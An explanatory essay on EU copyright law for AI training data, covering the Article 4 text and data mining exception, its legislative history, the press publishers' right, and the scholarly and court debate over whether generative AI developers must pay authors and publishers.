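# EU copyright rules for AI training data and the debate over paying authors and publishers

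## Background: how AI training copies works and what EU copyright controls

Generative AI models produce text, images, music or code on request. Developers train them on huge collections of existing material, much of it protected by copyright. The central EU rule on copying this material is Article 4 of Directive (EU) 2019/790 on copyright in the digital single market (the CDSM Directive). Article 4 allows anyone, including companies, to copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital text and data to find information such as patterns and correlations. The copier must have lawful access to the work, and the rightholder (the author, publisher, record label or other holder of the rights) can opt out. The directive sets no payment for the copying.

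Many authors and publishers think AI developers should pay to train on their work, and in March 2026 the European Parliament took up their case. The argument depends partly on what happens inside a computer during training, because copyright covers particular acts, above all copying, and a developer may copy the same text many times before finishing a model.

### One article's path through a language model

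A company training a large language model (LLM), the type of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, usually collects articles with a crawler, a program that visits web pages automatically. When the crawler visits an 800-word article on a regional newspaper's website, the newspaper's server sends the page and the crawler saves a copy to disk. Some developers instead download an archive of pages that another organisation has crawled, in which case both the developer and that organisation have copied the article.

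The saved page also contains menus, advertisements and a cookie notice. Software strips these out and stores the remaining text in a new file, which is another copy. Other programs remove duplicates and spam. Developers can also filter for legal reasons. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, suggests in its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) that they leave out websites that clearly oppose scraping, the bulk extraction of web content. If the article passes the filters, it goes into the training dataset, which developers commonly keep on several machines.

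A model works on numbers, so the developer next splits the text into tokens and replaces each one with its number from a fixed list. A token is a short chunk of text, often a whole common word or a piece of a rarer one. The article becomes a sequence of a little over a thousand numbers, which anyone who has the list can normally turn back into the original text. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker, in Verfassungsblog's *Copyright, AI, and the Future of Internet Search before the CJEU* (2025), leaves open whether this conversion counts as a separate act of copying, but he points out that someone has to copy the text at least temporarily before software can break it up.

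Training itself is a long series of guesses. The computer loads a stretch of tokens into memory, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software then compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows in the article. The standard penalty, or loss, is L = −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Suppose the article reads "the council rejected the budget" and the model gave "budget" a probability of 0.1. The loss is about 2.3. Had the model given it 0.5, the loss would have been about 0.7. The training program works out how a small change in each of the model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine its output, would affect the loss. In the simplest version it then updates every weight by the rule

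new weight = old weight − η × (∂L/∂w),

where ∂L/∂w is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Then it moves on to more text. The article sits in the processor's memory only briefly, but EU law counts temporary copies as copies. It also exempts some of them, namely transient copies that form an essential part of a technical process and have no economic significance of their own. A dataset that stays on disk for months is much harder to fit into that exemption.

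Training leaves the developer with a file of weights, and it is harder to say whether this file is itself a copy of the article. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, explain that weights hold statistical relationships learned from the training data and do not store information the way a familiar database does. Yet researchers have extracted some copyrighted works from some models word for word, or nearly so, which is evidence that those models memorised them. If a memorised article counts as a copy, then every duplicate of the weights that the developer installs on a server is presumably one too. Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to find a copy only where the work is easy to extract. (Lemley has represented defendants in several of the American lawsuits, including ones against Meta and Anthropic.) European courts have begun to rule on the same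 question under their own laws.

According to the law firm William Fry, Google argues that its Gemini chatbot does not store or retrieve copies of articles, but tokenises training data and generates new text from probabilities. This is at least plausible as a description of how weights work, but it is less convincing for the earlier stages, where the dataset contains the full article.

### Retrieval: using an article to answer a question

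Training stops at some date, so a model's weights contain nothing about later events, such as this morning's council meeting. Chatbots get newer information through retrieval, also known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) or grounding. When a user asks about the council's budget vote, the system searches for relevant pages and fetches a newspaper article, either from the live website or from a stored version. It adds the text to the model's input with the question, and the model writes an answer from both without any change to its weights.

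Copies can arise here in any stored version the system searches, in the text it passes to the model, and in the answer, if the answer repeats the article's wording. An answer may report the result of the vote, because copyright protects the way an author expresses something and not the facts. The same limit applies to publishers' separate right in their press publications, according to *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union on *Like Company v Google*. This is the first generative AI case to reach that court. Like Company, which runs Hungarian web portals, sued after Gemini gave a detailed summary of its article about a celebrity's plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton.

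Retrieval also threatens a publisher's income more directly than training does, because a reader who gets the story from a chatbot may never open the newspaper's page and see the ads that bring in revenue.

### Who may refuse and who gets paid

Copyright consists mainly of exclusive rights to authorise or forbid uses of a work. The most important one for training is the reproduction right. Article 2 of the InfoSoc Directive (Directive 2001/29/EC), as set out in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026), covers direct and indirect copies, temporary and permanent ones, in any form, of all or part of a work. In *Infopaq*, the Court of Justice held that copying as few as eleven words may count as reproducing part of a work if those words reflect the author's originality. The exclusive right to make a work available to the public online matters more for a chatbot's answers than for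 its training.

The journalist who wrote the article is its author, but an employment or freelance contract usually gives the newspaper the necessary rights. The newspaper also has its own related right. Related rights protect people and companies who contribute something other than authorship, such as performers, record producers and broadcasters. Article 15 of the CDSM Directive added press publishers to this group in 2019, giving them control over online uses of their publications by internet services, except for individual words and very short extracts.

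An exception allows a particular use without the rightholder's permission. Quotation for criticism is an old example. Article 4 is a newer one, but unusually, the rightholder can cancel it by reserving the rights, in machine-readable form if the work is online. Where no exception applies, the developer needs a licence, a contract that permits the use on agreed terms.

Legislators have also created ways to pay rightholders for uses they cannot forbid. One is a statutory remuneration right, which entitles the holder to payment for such a use. When a radio station plays a commercial recording, for example, EU law entitles the performers and the record producer to share a single equitable payment, but does not require that they be able to forbid the broadcast. Another is a levy, which is less closely tied to individual uses. Many member states allow people to make private copies of music and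 films, and compensate rightholders by charging manufacturers or importers a fee on devices and storage media. Collective management organisations, which act for large numbers of rightholders, typically collect and distribute this money.

Suppose the developer wants to copy the council article for training. With invented figures, the outcomes would be these:

| Rule that applies to the copy | Can the newspaper refuse? | What the developer pays |
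|---|---|---|
| Exclusive right or related right, with no exception | Yes | Whatever the two sides agree in a licence, say €10. The journalist's part depends on contract and national law. |
| Exception without an opt-out | No | Nothing |
| Exception with an opt-out, as in Article 4 | Yes, by reserving its rights | Nothing, unless the newspaper opts out and then sells a licence |
| Exception with a statutory remuneration right | No | A fee under a tariff, say €2, to whichever rightholders the law names |
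| Exception with a levy | No | Say 1% of revenue into a common fund, which pays out under its own distribution rules |

### The three-step test and territoriality

EU legislators can only create copyright exceptions that pass the three-step test, which international treaties and EU law impose. The test dates from the 1967 revision of the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty. An exception may apply only in certain special cases, must not conflict with a normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the rightholder's legitimate interests. Article 7 of the CDSM Directive applies the test to the mining exceptions.

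For the council article, the question under the middle part is whether selling training licences is now a normal way for a newspaper to earn money. The last part allows some harm to authors, and payment can affect whether that harm is unreasonable. The delegates who drafted the test in 1967 gave photocopying as an example. They thought a rather large number of copies for use in industrial companies might not harm authors unreasonably, provided the law secured them equitable remuneration. Campaigners for payment can therefore use the test to challenge an exception that does not require it. However, the test does not entitle a journalist to a fee, and an exception that fails it may only have to be narrowed.

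The EU has 27 national copyright laws rather than a single one, and although directives have brought them closer together, each applies only to acts on its own territory. German law governs the copies if the developer crawls, stores and trains on servers in Frankfurt, but American law governs them if it does all of this in Virginia, even if it later sells the chatbot to Germans. German law can still apply to an answer that reproduces the article for a reader in Germany, because that use reaches the German public. Developers can therefore choose, to some extent, which country's law governs their training, and any payment that depends on copying inside the EU gives them a reason to train elsewhere.

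### Who makes the rules

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes legislation. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of national ministers, amend and adopt it. Parliament can ask the Commission to propose a law but generally cannot propose one itself. Most EU copyright law consists of directives, which each member state must write into national law, and the national versions can differ in detail.

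National courts then apply those laws. A court unsure what EU law means can ask the Court of Justice of the European Union in Luxembourg, as a Budapest court did in *Like Company*. The answer binds the court that asked and other national courts facing a similar problem, but the Court of Justice does not decide the national dispute itself. In many cases, one of its Advocates General first proposes a solution in an independent opinion, which does not bind the judges. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar delivered the opinion in *Like Company* on 3 November 2026, and the court has not yet given its judgment.

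### Personal data, product data and the missing payment

Other EU laws on data protect different interests. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits the use of information about identifiable people, known as personal data. If the article quotes a councillor, the GDPR gives rights over that information to the councillor, not to the journalist as its author. The Data Act governs access to data from connected products such as cars and industrial machines. The Commission's Digital Omnibus package of November 2025 would amend both laws. One proposal would confirm in the GDPR that developers may process personal data for AI on the basis of a "legitimate interest", without asking for consent. Member states opposed this in a compromise text of April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. By 21 October, the Council had changed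 its position. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that its negotiating position accepts legitimate interest as a basis but keeps people's right to object and the requirement to balance interests. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) expects Parliament to settle its own position in February 2027, and only then can the two institutions negotiate a final text. Even if the change becomes law, a legitimate interest under the GDPR will not give a developer permission under copyright.

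None of these laws obliges a developer to pay a journalist for training on an article. An exclusive right lets its holder refuse permission, and it earns money only if the holder grants permission for a fee. Article 4 removes the developer's need for permission, so the newspaper has nothing to sell unless it opts out. Even then, the developer can leave the article out and train on something else. The councillor's objection under the GDPR would likewise reduce the training data without producing a fee.

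Two provisions of the CDSM Directive concern authors' income. Article 18 entitles authors to appropriate and proportionate remuneration when they license or transfer their exclusive rights, and Article 15 entitles journalists to an appropriate share of what publishers receive from internet services under the press publishers' right. Both apply to money from deals, which Article 4 makes unnecessary. In the Verfassungsblog essay, Hacker argues that Article 4 does cover the training of generative models and finds this troubling because creators then receive nothing unless a contract provides for it.

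## 2016 to 2021: the text and data mining exceptions are written

In September 2016, the European Commission proposed letting only universities and other research organisations mine works, and only for scientific research. Over the next two and a half years, negotiators added Article 4, which allows commercial mining, largely because national governments wanted it. The Commission had also explained why researchers should not have to pay, and the negotiators kept that explanation almost unchanged after opening mining to companies. Part of the present dispute about payment comes from that decision.

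### How one exception became two

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) compared four options for text and data mining. One was industry self-regulation. The other three were exceptions that every member state would have to adopt, covering either non-commercial scientific research only, scientific research of any kind by a limited group of organisations, or mining by everyone. The Commission chose the exception for a limited group as the most proportionate. It would let a university mine journal articles in partnership with a pharmaceutical company, but would not let the company do so on its own. The Commission saw no need to compensate rightholders, because an exception of this "nature and scope" should do them minimal harm.

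Critics soon objected that the proposal left out businesses. *An EU text and data mining exception* (2017), a post on the intellectual property blog IPKat, pointed out that the Commission had announced its digital strategy in 2015 as a way to help European start-ups and small companies, but that the mining proposal gave them nothing. In *Proposal for a directive of the European Parliament and the Council*, CSC, a Finnish computing centre for research, asked the legislators to extend the exception "all the way to commercial actors".

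The change began in the Council. *The New Copyright Directive* (Hugenholtz, 2019) traces it to a proposal by the Dutch delegation. By December 2017, under Estonia's presidency, the draft contained a new Article 3a, which let member states allow temporary copies for mining unless the rightholder had expressly reserved that use (Council of the European Union, 2017). The Council's progress note gives the example of someone briefly copying publicly available online content during the analysis without keeping a permanent copy. Several governments supported the idea and a couple opposed it. In April 2018, a second note attributed the article to a request from "many delegations" (Council of the European Union, 2018). Some governments wanted to narrow it, for instance to works freely available online, but most did not.

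Parliament was moving in a similar direction. A text from 24 May 2018, *Draft compromise amendments on Text and data mining* (2018), already included the condition that the rightholder had not reserved mining "in a machine readable format". Parliament adopted its official position in September. According to *The European Parliament's position on the Digital Single Market Directive* (2018), a summary by the international library federation IFLA, this position would have let anyone with legal access to a work mine it unless the rightholder objected, but each member state could decide whether to adopt the exception.

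Parliament and the Council entered their final negotiations in October 2018 with an optional exception and came out with a mandatory one, a change Hugenholtz credits to Parliament. They also removed the word "temporary". Under the Council's April draft, nobody could keep copies beyond the mining process, whereas the final Article 4 lets a company keep them for as long as mining requires. This is important to AI developers, who may store a training dataset for months and use it more than once.

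The negotiators reached a deal on 13 February 2019 and Parliament approved it on 26 March, according to the opening post in Kluwer Copyright Blog's series *The New Copyright Directive* (2019). Member states had until 7 June 2021 to write the directive into national law. The law firm Arthur Cox (2020) warned clients that the two exceptions were narrow and would probably lead to legal debate about their limits.

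### The conditions for mining

Articles 3 and 4 of the final text, *Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), permit copying works and extracting material from databases for text and data mining. Neither permits publication, so a developer who may copy an article to analyse it cannot rely on these exceptions to show the article to users.

Anyone can use the Article 4 exception, but Article 3 is limited to research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as publicly accessible libraries, museums and archives. The Council added the heritage institutions. A research organisation must be non-profit, reinvest all its profits in research, or have a public-interest mission that a member state recognises. It does not qualify if a company controls it and gets preferential access to its results. A qualifying organisation may use a private partner's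 staff and tools for the mining.

Both articles require **lawful access** to the work. A subscription or an open access licence is enough, as is free availability online. An AI company would therefore normally have lawful access to a newspaper article that anyone can read for free, but presumably not to one it reached by getting around a paywall without subscribing.

Mining under Article 3 must serve scientific research, which includes the humanities. Article 4 sets no such limit, so a company can mine to develop a product. Article 4 also covers computer programs, unlike Article 3, which helps anyone training a model to write code.

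**Keeping copies.** Researchers may keep their copies for further research and to let others verify their results, but they must store them securely. Under Article 4, anyone may keep copies "for as long as is necessary" for mining. The directive sets no fixed period, and a developer that regularly trains new models could argue that it always needs them. *Articles 3-4*, a guide by White and Bogataj Jančič that represents the views of the library association LIBER and the digital rights group Communia, describes researchers' freedom to keep copies as the main difference between the two exceptions, because neither a contract nor technical protection can take it away.

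A rightholder cannot opt out of Article 3. If a publisher's subscription contract forbids a university to mine, Article 7 makes that term unenforceable, although the publisher may still take proportionate measures to protect its servers from overload. Article 7 does not override contracts that forbid mining under Article 4, and rightholders can opt out of that exception by reserving the use expressly and "in an appropriate manner". For content that is publicly available online, only machine-readable means are appropriate under recital 18, but its examples include a website's terms and conditions as well as metadata. Litigants have since disputed whether an ordinary sentence in those terms is machine-readable. For content that is not publicly available online, a contract or a unilateral declaration may be enough.

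A newspaper that opts out can therefore refuse a chatbot company but not a university. Hugenholtz recognised in 2019 that the opt-out "creates and legitimizes a derivative market" for mining, but he expected most content owners to have no incentive to forbid mining or charge for it. His main exception was scientific publishers, some of which already sold mining services. He worried more that commercial miners would depend on content owners' permission and be at a disadvantage to their American competitors. This concern was reasonable when few newspapers had anyone asking to buy their archives as training data.

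### A new right for press publishers

The same directive gave press publishers a right of their own. Before 2019, a newspaper that wanted to act against a news aggregator generally had to rely on rights it had acquired from its journalists and photographers, and prove that it held them. The Commission proposed an exclusive right lasting 20 years. Some governments preferred a milder solution, in which courts would presume that a publisher could license and enforce the rights in its articles. The final directive adopted the exclusive right but cut it to two years, counted from the 1 January after publication. An article published in March 2020 lost this protection at the end of 2022, while the journalist's copyright lasts for 70 years after his or her death.

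Besides facts, the right does not cover hyperlinks, private or non-commercial uses by individuals, or scientific journals. The hardest point in the negotiations was how much of an article a service could show for free. In April 2018, most governments wanted to protect an extract of any length only if it was original, as in ordinary copyright. By January 2019, the presidency was asking them to accept "a moderate quantitative approach" (Council of the European Union, 2019). The final text excludes "individual words or very short extracts". It sets no word limit, but recital 58 says the exclusion should not be read so broadly that the right loses its effect.

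Article 4 expressly restricts both ordinary copyright and publishers' new right, so a publisher must opt out before it can use either against a company's mining. The Court of Justice is now considering the separate question of how the new right applies to a chatbot's answers.

### What EU law already meant by payment

By 2019, EU copyright law had several terms for different kinds of payment owed to authors. The oldest relevant term is "fair compensation", which rightholders must receive under the 2001 InfoSoc Directive where a member state allows private copying or photocopying.

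The Court of Justice explained the term "fair compensation" in *Padawan* (2010). SGAE, a collective management organisation, had demanded that Padawan, a Spanish shop, pay the national private copying levy on the blank CDs, DVDs and MP3 players it sold. The court held that fair compensation has a single meaning throughout the EU and that states must calculate it from the harm that the private copying exception causes to authors. In principle, the person who makes the copy should pay for that harm. Because collecting from every household is impractical, a state may instead charge the companies that supply the equipment, which can pass the cost on to buyers. The state does not have to prove that each buyer copies anything, but it may not apply the levy indiscriminately, including to equipment that businesses buy for purposes clearly unrelated to private copying.

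*Reprobel* (2015) concerned who receives the compensation for copying. Reprobel, which collected the Belgian photocopying levy, had asked Hewlett-Packard for €49.20 on each of its multifunction printers. Belgian law gave publishers half of the proceeds. The court ruled that a state could not give publishers part of the authors' compensation without requiring that the authors benefit from it at least indirectly. It reasoned that the InfoSoc Directive does not include publishers among the holders of the reproduction right, so they suffer no harm of their own from the exceptions to it.

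Publishers wanted the legislators to undo this, and Article 16 largely does. A member state may now treat an author's transfer or licence of a right to a publisher as a sufficient basis for the publisher to share in compensation for uses under an exception. Recital 60 mentions 12 November 2015, the date of the *Reprobel* judgment, in explaining why states with older sharing schemes may keep them. Article 16 only allows publishers to share what a national scheme already collects, and does not create any compensation itself.

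"Appropriate and proportionate remuneration" in Article 18 concerns contracts. Parliament demanded the provision, and by December 2018 it had become one of the last obstacles to a deal. According to another note from the Council of the European Union (December 2018), many governments supported fair pay as an aim but feared vague terms, paperwork and damage to freedom of contract. Several wanted to move the principle into a recital. The presidency, which considered the point extremely important to Parliament, suggested an enforceable article that left the details to national law, in exchange for equally important concessions. Its draft required only "appropriate" remuneration, and the final text added "and proportionate". Recital 73 ties the amount to the actual or potential economic value of the rights. Under the recital, a lump sum can satisfy this but should not be the rule.

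The journalists' share of press revenue, in Article 15(5), was also still open in December 2018. The directive does not set a percentage.

| Payment | Who pays | Who receives it | Why mining under Article 4 does not trigger it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair compensation, InfoSoc Directive | The person copying, in practice through a levy on suppliers of equipment | Authors and other holders of the reproduction right | A company's training copies are neither private copies nor photocopies |
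| Publishers' share, Article 16 | Nobody new | Publishers, from compensation already due | Without compensation for mining, there is nothing to share |
| Appropriate and proportionate remuneration, Article 18 | The publisher, record label or other party to the contract | Authors and performers | The developer needs no licence |
| Share of press revenue, Article 15(5) | The press publisher | Authors of works in the publication | The developer pays the publisher nothing |

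The contractual rights do matter if a newspaper opts out and sells a training licence, because the journalist could then claim part of the fee from the newspaper, though not from the AI company.

### Do recitals 17 and 18 rule out compensation?

A member state could try to impose its own levy on commercial miners. The main obstacle is recital 17. Recitals are the numbered reasons at the beginning of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they are not binding by themselves.

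According to the recital, any harm to rightholders would be minimal because "the exception" is "limited to entities carrying out scientific research". Member states should therefore "not provide for compensation" for uses under "the text and data mining exceptions introduced by this Directive". The reasoning concerns a single exception for researchers, but the conclusion refers to exceptions in the plural.

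There is a good case for taking the plural literally, because the directive introduces two mining exceptions, in Articles 3 and 4, and the phrase naturally means both. The Council's draft of April 2018 used the singular in the same sentence, "the text and data mining exception". The drafters changed it to the plural during the following year, when the exception for commercial mining became mandatory, and may well have done so to include Article 4. Article 5 also supports this reading. It expressly allows member states to require fair compensation when schools use works in digital teaching, and the mining articles contain no similar provision.

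Recital 17 can be read as ruling out compensation only for the research exception. The word "therefore" makes the ban on compensation depend on minimal harm, and the harm is minimal because only research bodies benefit. A company training a commercial chatbot is not a research body. Article 4 is explained separately in recital 18, which begins with uses beyond scientific research, in business decisions and new technologies. Recital 18 does not rule out compensation. It says rightholders should remain able to license uses outside the research exception, although it then creates an exception for many of those uses. The early drafts had the same structure. A summary of the Council's position, *Coreper agrees common position on text of draft DSM Directive* (2018), lists the absence of compensation as a feature of the research exception and describes the optional exception separately. A few months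 after the directive was adopted, Hugenholtz also discussed recital 17 only in connection with Article 3.

Recital 35 of the InfoSoc Directive had already accepted that no payment may be due where the harm to a rightholder is minimal. The 2019 directive applies that idea to research but contains no similar assessment of commercial mining. Supporters of the directive could answer that the opt-out makes such an assessment unnecessary, since a rightholder who expects harm can refuse. But refusing is easier for a newspaper with its own website than for a poet whose work appears on other people's sites.

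The narrower reading fits the reasoning of recital 17 better, but it requires treating the plural as a drafting slip or explaining it in some other way. A government that introduced a national levy on commercial mining would therefore be taking a legal risk. Recital 17 does not constrain the EU's own legislators in the same way, because it is addressed to member states and a new directive could replace it. The recital also does not affect licence fees, which are payment for permission and not compensation for an exception.

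### Did the legislators have generative AI in mind?

The EU's legislators knew that mining was useful for more than academic research. Recital 18 mentions "the development of new applications or technologies", and Parliament added a line saying that copyright law should be future-proof. The definition of mining also became more open. The Commission's version gave patterns, trends and correlations as examples of the information that mining might generate, and the final text adds that the information "is not limited to" these. Specialists knew about the connection with AI. Hugenholtz wrote in July 2019 that much of AI's current and future development depended on mining, and gave translation and speech recognition as examples. He also mentioned the Next Rembrandt, a project that analysed Rembrandt's works and produced a new portrait in his style.

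There is much less evidence that anyone in the negotiations expected chatbots that would summarise the news or write articles. The Council's example from 2017 was a quick analysis that left no permanent copies. Parliament's 2018 text, as shown in the Council's comparison of drafts (September 2018), described mining as the "reading and analysis" of stored information, and treated the copying needed to prepare that information as the part relevant to copyright. Hacker's Verfassungsblog essay says the legislators probably did not specifically consider transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, which researchers introduced in 2017. The timing supports this view, since OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early model that could write several plausible paragraphs, on 14 February 2019, the day after the negotiators had finished. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, well after the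 deadline for national laws.

The drafters of these provisions were probably thinking of software that finds information in works rather than software that competes with them. That doesn't settle whether Article 4 covers generative AI, since legislators often write broad definitions because they cannot foresee every technology. But it does make it hard to read their silence about paying for commercial mining as a considered decision that chatbot developers should train for free.

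## 2022 to 2024: does the exception cover generative AI?

Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT three months later. Authors and publishers soon asked what allowed AI companies to copy their work. American developers could invoke fair use, a general defence that courts apply case by case. EU copyright law has no equivalent, so developers in Europe pointed to Article 4.

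The European Commission agreed with them. Commissioner Thierry Breton answered on its behalf that the exceptions balanced protecting rightholders against the need to facilitate mining, "including by AI developers" (Bonadio, Frosio and colleagues, 2026, *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*). Most scholars have since taken a similar view. Quintais (2025), in *Generative AI, copyright and the AI Act*, considers it "mostly settled" that the definition of mining covers the training of generative models.

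The best-known challenge came from Germany. Initiative Urheberrecht, an alliance of authors' organisations, commissioned a study from a legal scholar and a computer scientist in spring 2024, and the two presented it in the European Parliament that September, according to the alliance's press release, *Study Reveals* (2024). In the study, *Copyright law & training of generative AI*, Dornis and Stober (2024) conclude that Article 4 does not cover the training of generative models. Dornis (2024) argues in a separate article, *The Training of Generative AI Is Not Text and Data Mining*, that training on protected works without licences therefore infringes copyright. Quintais finds this position hard to reconcile with the legislation.

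### Does training fit the definition?

Both sides accept that developers copy works. Andres Guadamuz, a legal scholar at the University of Sussex, thinks Article 4 covers training, but he writes in *Do androids dream of electric copyright?*, a post on his blog TechnoLlama, that someone always has to make a copy at some stage. Bonadio and colleagues, including Guadamuz, argue that adjusting a model's weights is not itself copying, but accept that the steps around it can produce copies. A developer therefore needs an exception or a licence.

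The directive defines mining as "any automated analytical technique" that analyses digital text and data "in order to generate information". Training is automated, and it analyses text to produce weights that hold information about which tokens tend to follow which. Guadamuz says in TechnoLlama's *We need to talk about the EU TDM exception and AI training* that neural networks literally extract patterns from data. Article 4 covers commercial as well as non-commercial mining.

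Critics have a stronger argument based on the words "in order to" in the definition. A company trains a chatbot to get a product that writes, and the information in the weights is only a means to that end. But most commercial mining has a further aim. A drug company mines journal articles to sell a medicine, and recital 18 of the directive mentions developing new applications and technologies. If having a further aim took an analysis outside the definition, Article 4 would cover very little.

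### Information and expression

Dornis and Stober's main objection is that mining extracts only semantic information, whereas generative training also extracts syntactic information. Semantic information is roughly what a text tells the reader. Syntactic information is how the author put it, including the choice and order of words, and this is where copyright-protected expression lies.

A conventional mining program might go through 10,000 local news articles and find that councils rejected a third of their budgets. It would give the same answer if every journalist had used different words. Training a language model, however, depends on the exact words. If an article reads "the council rejected the budget" and the model gave "rejected" a low probability, the loss is high, even if the model favoured "blocked", which means much the same. Dornis and Stober are therefore right that training makes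 use of authors' wording. Funta and Krásná (2025), in *Legal limitations and justifications in the training and deployment of generative AI*, also think that such differences from traditional mining generally keep training outside the exceptions.

The legal relevance of this difference is less clear. The definition refers to analysing "text and data" and does not limit this to the facts in a text. Literary scholars have long used software to identify the author of an anonymous work from the frequency of ordinary words, which is surely text mining even though it looks only at style. Machine translation poses a bigger problem for Dornis and Stober. A translation program has to learn wording because it produces sentences. Only months after the directive was final, Hugenholtz listed translation among the technologies that depended on mining. Google's researchers had also tested the transformer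 mainly on translation when they introduced it.

Copyright does not protect everything about wording either. Nobody owns the phrase "rejected the budget", and much of what a model learns from thousands of articles is similarly unprotected, such as grammar, common phrases and the usual structure of a news report. Original expression becomes an issue when the model learns a passage from one work well enough to reproduce it. Showing that training uses syntactic information is therefore not enough to take it outside Article 4. Dornis and Stober also need their further argument that the model ends up containing copies.

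### Does a model contain the works?

Dornis and Stober argue that training reproduces works because it creates a representation of them in the model's vector space, the numerical form in which the model processes text. If they are right, a company that offered a chatbot online, or a model for download, would be making every work inside it available to the public, which Article 4 does not permit. They add that German law would apply to such an offer to users in Germany, wherever the company had trained the model. Companies would then largely be unable to avoid EU copyright by training in the United States.

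Bonadio and colleagues, whose research Google funded, reply that nobody can recognise an article in a table of weights. They describe memorisation as rare and largely confined to material that appears many times in the training data, such as famous poems and song lyrics. Developers can reduce it by removing duplicates. They also discuss an experiment in which researchers used thousands of successive prompts to extract text from *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, which is unusually easy to extract because it appears so often on the web. Guadamuz (2026) goes further in *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright?*, writing that a model "does not contain any copies as such".

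The European Parliament's *Technological Aspects of Generative AI in the Context of Copyright* (2025), a briefing for its legal affairs committee, describes training as leaving "persistent functional dependencies" on the data. Rightholders can fairly cite this against the idea that a model no longer depends on a work once it has learned from it. But a model can depend on a work without containing a copy of it. Leaving a particular article out of the training data might have produced a very slightly different model, yet the model trained on that article may still be unable to reproduce a single sentence of it.

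This part of the dispute depends largely on technical facts that vary from work to work. The rarity of memorisation is a good argument against the claim that all training falls outside Article 4, but it does not defeat the complaint of a songwriter whose lyrics a chatbot can recite. Proof that a model memorised one song also does not show that it contains a copy of the council article.

Bonadio and colleagues suggest that Article 4 might also cover memorised works, because it lets miners keep their copies for as long as mining requires. This seems doubtful, since a company selling a finished chatbot can hardly say that it needs the memorised lyrics for further analysis. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a Munich court accepted in 2025 that Article 4 covers copies made for analysis, but not memorised lyrics.

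### What did legislators intend?

Guadamuz thinks he may have helped start the argument that legislators never meant the exceptions to cover AI. He wrote in a 2023 paper that they had drafted the exceptions with a very specific type of mining in mind and had repeatedly used medical research to justify them. Other papers cited this, but he now calls the conclusion drawn from it historically inaccurate. As evidence, he quotes Parliament's press release on the directive's adoption, which gave the purpose of the mining provisions as "to contribute to the development of data analytics and artificial intelligence".

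This shows that legislators knew about AI in general. Dornis and Stober make a narrower claim, that legislators did not foresee AI that produces creative work or how it would affect people who make a living from such work. Several people who disagree with them about Article 4 concede much of this. Text+, a German research consortium, accepts in *Why the training of Large Language Models falls within the scope of...* that legislators may not have anticipated the training of language models, but replies that they made the definition broad so that it would cover future technology. However, the Court of Justice usually interprets exceptions to copyright strictly, so a broad definition may not be enough on its own.

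The AI Act of 2024 gave a much better argument to those who think Article 4 covers generative AI. It requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks, to identify and respect opt-outs made under Article 4. This requirement would make little sense if building such a model did not involve text and data mining. Guadamuz considers it beyond reasonable doubt that the exception applies. Dornis and Stober find it hardly conceivable that lawmakers who had discussed the technology so little clearly intended to widen a 2019 exception after the fact. Bonadio and colleagues rely on the AI Act but regret that negotiators inserted the provision in the last round of talks, without an informed debate in Parliament.

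Recital 105 of the AI Act describes mining techniques as a way to carry out "the retrieval and analysis" of content when developing a model, but it does not equate mining with everything a developer does. Quintais reports that another scholar, Eleonora Rosati, therefore argues that not all copying in AI development counts as mining and that some later copies may fall outside the exception. The European Copyright Society (2025), a group of academics, thinks the exception can cover some training operations but certainly not every stage of a model's life.

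This middle position fits the two laws best. The AI Act makes it hard to argue that Article 4 is irrelevant to training, but it does not make Article 4 permit every copy a developer makes. The choice between these readings depends mostly on legal method, in particular how much weight a court gives a later law when interpreting an earlier one.

National governments and lobby groups have continued the argument. In September 2025, Italy passed a law permitting mining by AI systems, "including generative AI", under its national versions of Articles 3 and 4. Euroconsumers (2026), a consumer organisation, interprets the law as a clarification, not a new exception. The European Alliance for Research Excellence (2025), which campaigns to make mining easier, asked members of Parliament not to revisit "a debate that has already been resolved".

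The Council sent member states a questionnaire that, according to Text+, began by stating that the AI Act confirmed the relevance of the text and data mining exceptions to AI training. But Mondaq's *EU policy questionnaire on the relationship between generative artificial intelligence and copyright* reports that the member states' answers showed a need for clarity on several points, including whether the mining exception applies.

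### The three-step test

Dornis and Stober argue that even if training counts as mining, Article 4 could not cover it, because using authors' expression so comprehensively would conflict with the normal exploitation of their works. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025) places more weight on what the model produces. Outputs that people use as substitutes for the original works can affect the normal exploitation of those works, even where the outputs do not infringe copyright.

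*Text and Data Mining, Generative AI, and the Copyright Three-Step Test* questions whether the international three-step test applies to mining at all, because copies made for mining arguably fall outside the reproduction right in the treaties. But it accepts that national or regional legislation can impose the test, as the EU has done in Article 7 of the CDSM Directive. The doubt could therefore matter if the EU wanted to drop the test, but a court applying the current directive has to use it.

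One kind of income a newspaper might lose is fees from training licences. If a court counted these lost fees as a conflict with normal exploitation, its reasoning would be nearly circular, since newspapers can demand fees only if the exception does not apply. The argument becomes less circular once developers buy licences, because the exception could then damage a real market. Even so, a newspaper that wants to sell licences can opt out. How well this answers the argument depends on whether opting out works in practice.

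The other loss, of readers, is less closely connected with training than it first appears. The article about dolphins in *Like Company v Google* appeared in July 2023, but according to Bonadio and colleagues, the training data for the version of Gemini at issue ended that February. The model therefore cannot have trained on the article, and they think it probably produced its summary by retrieving the page. Opponents of Article 4 need evidence of harm from training copies, and losses caused by retrieval are not such evidence.

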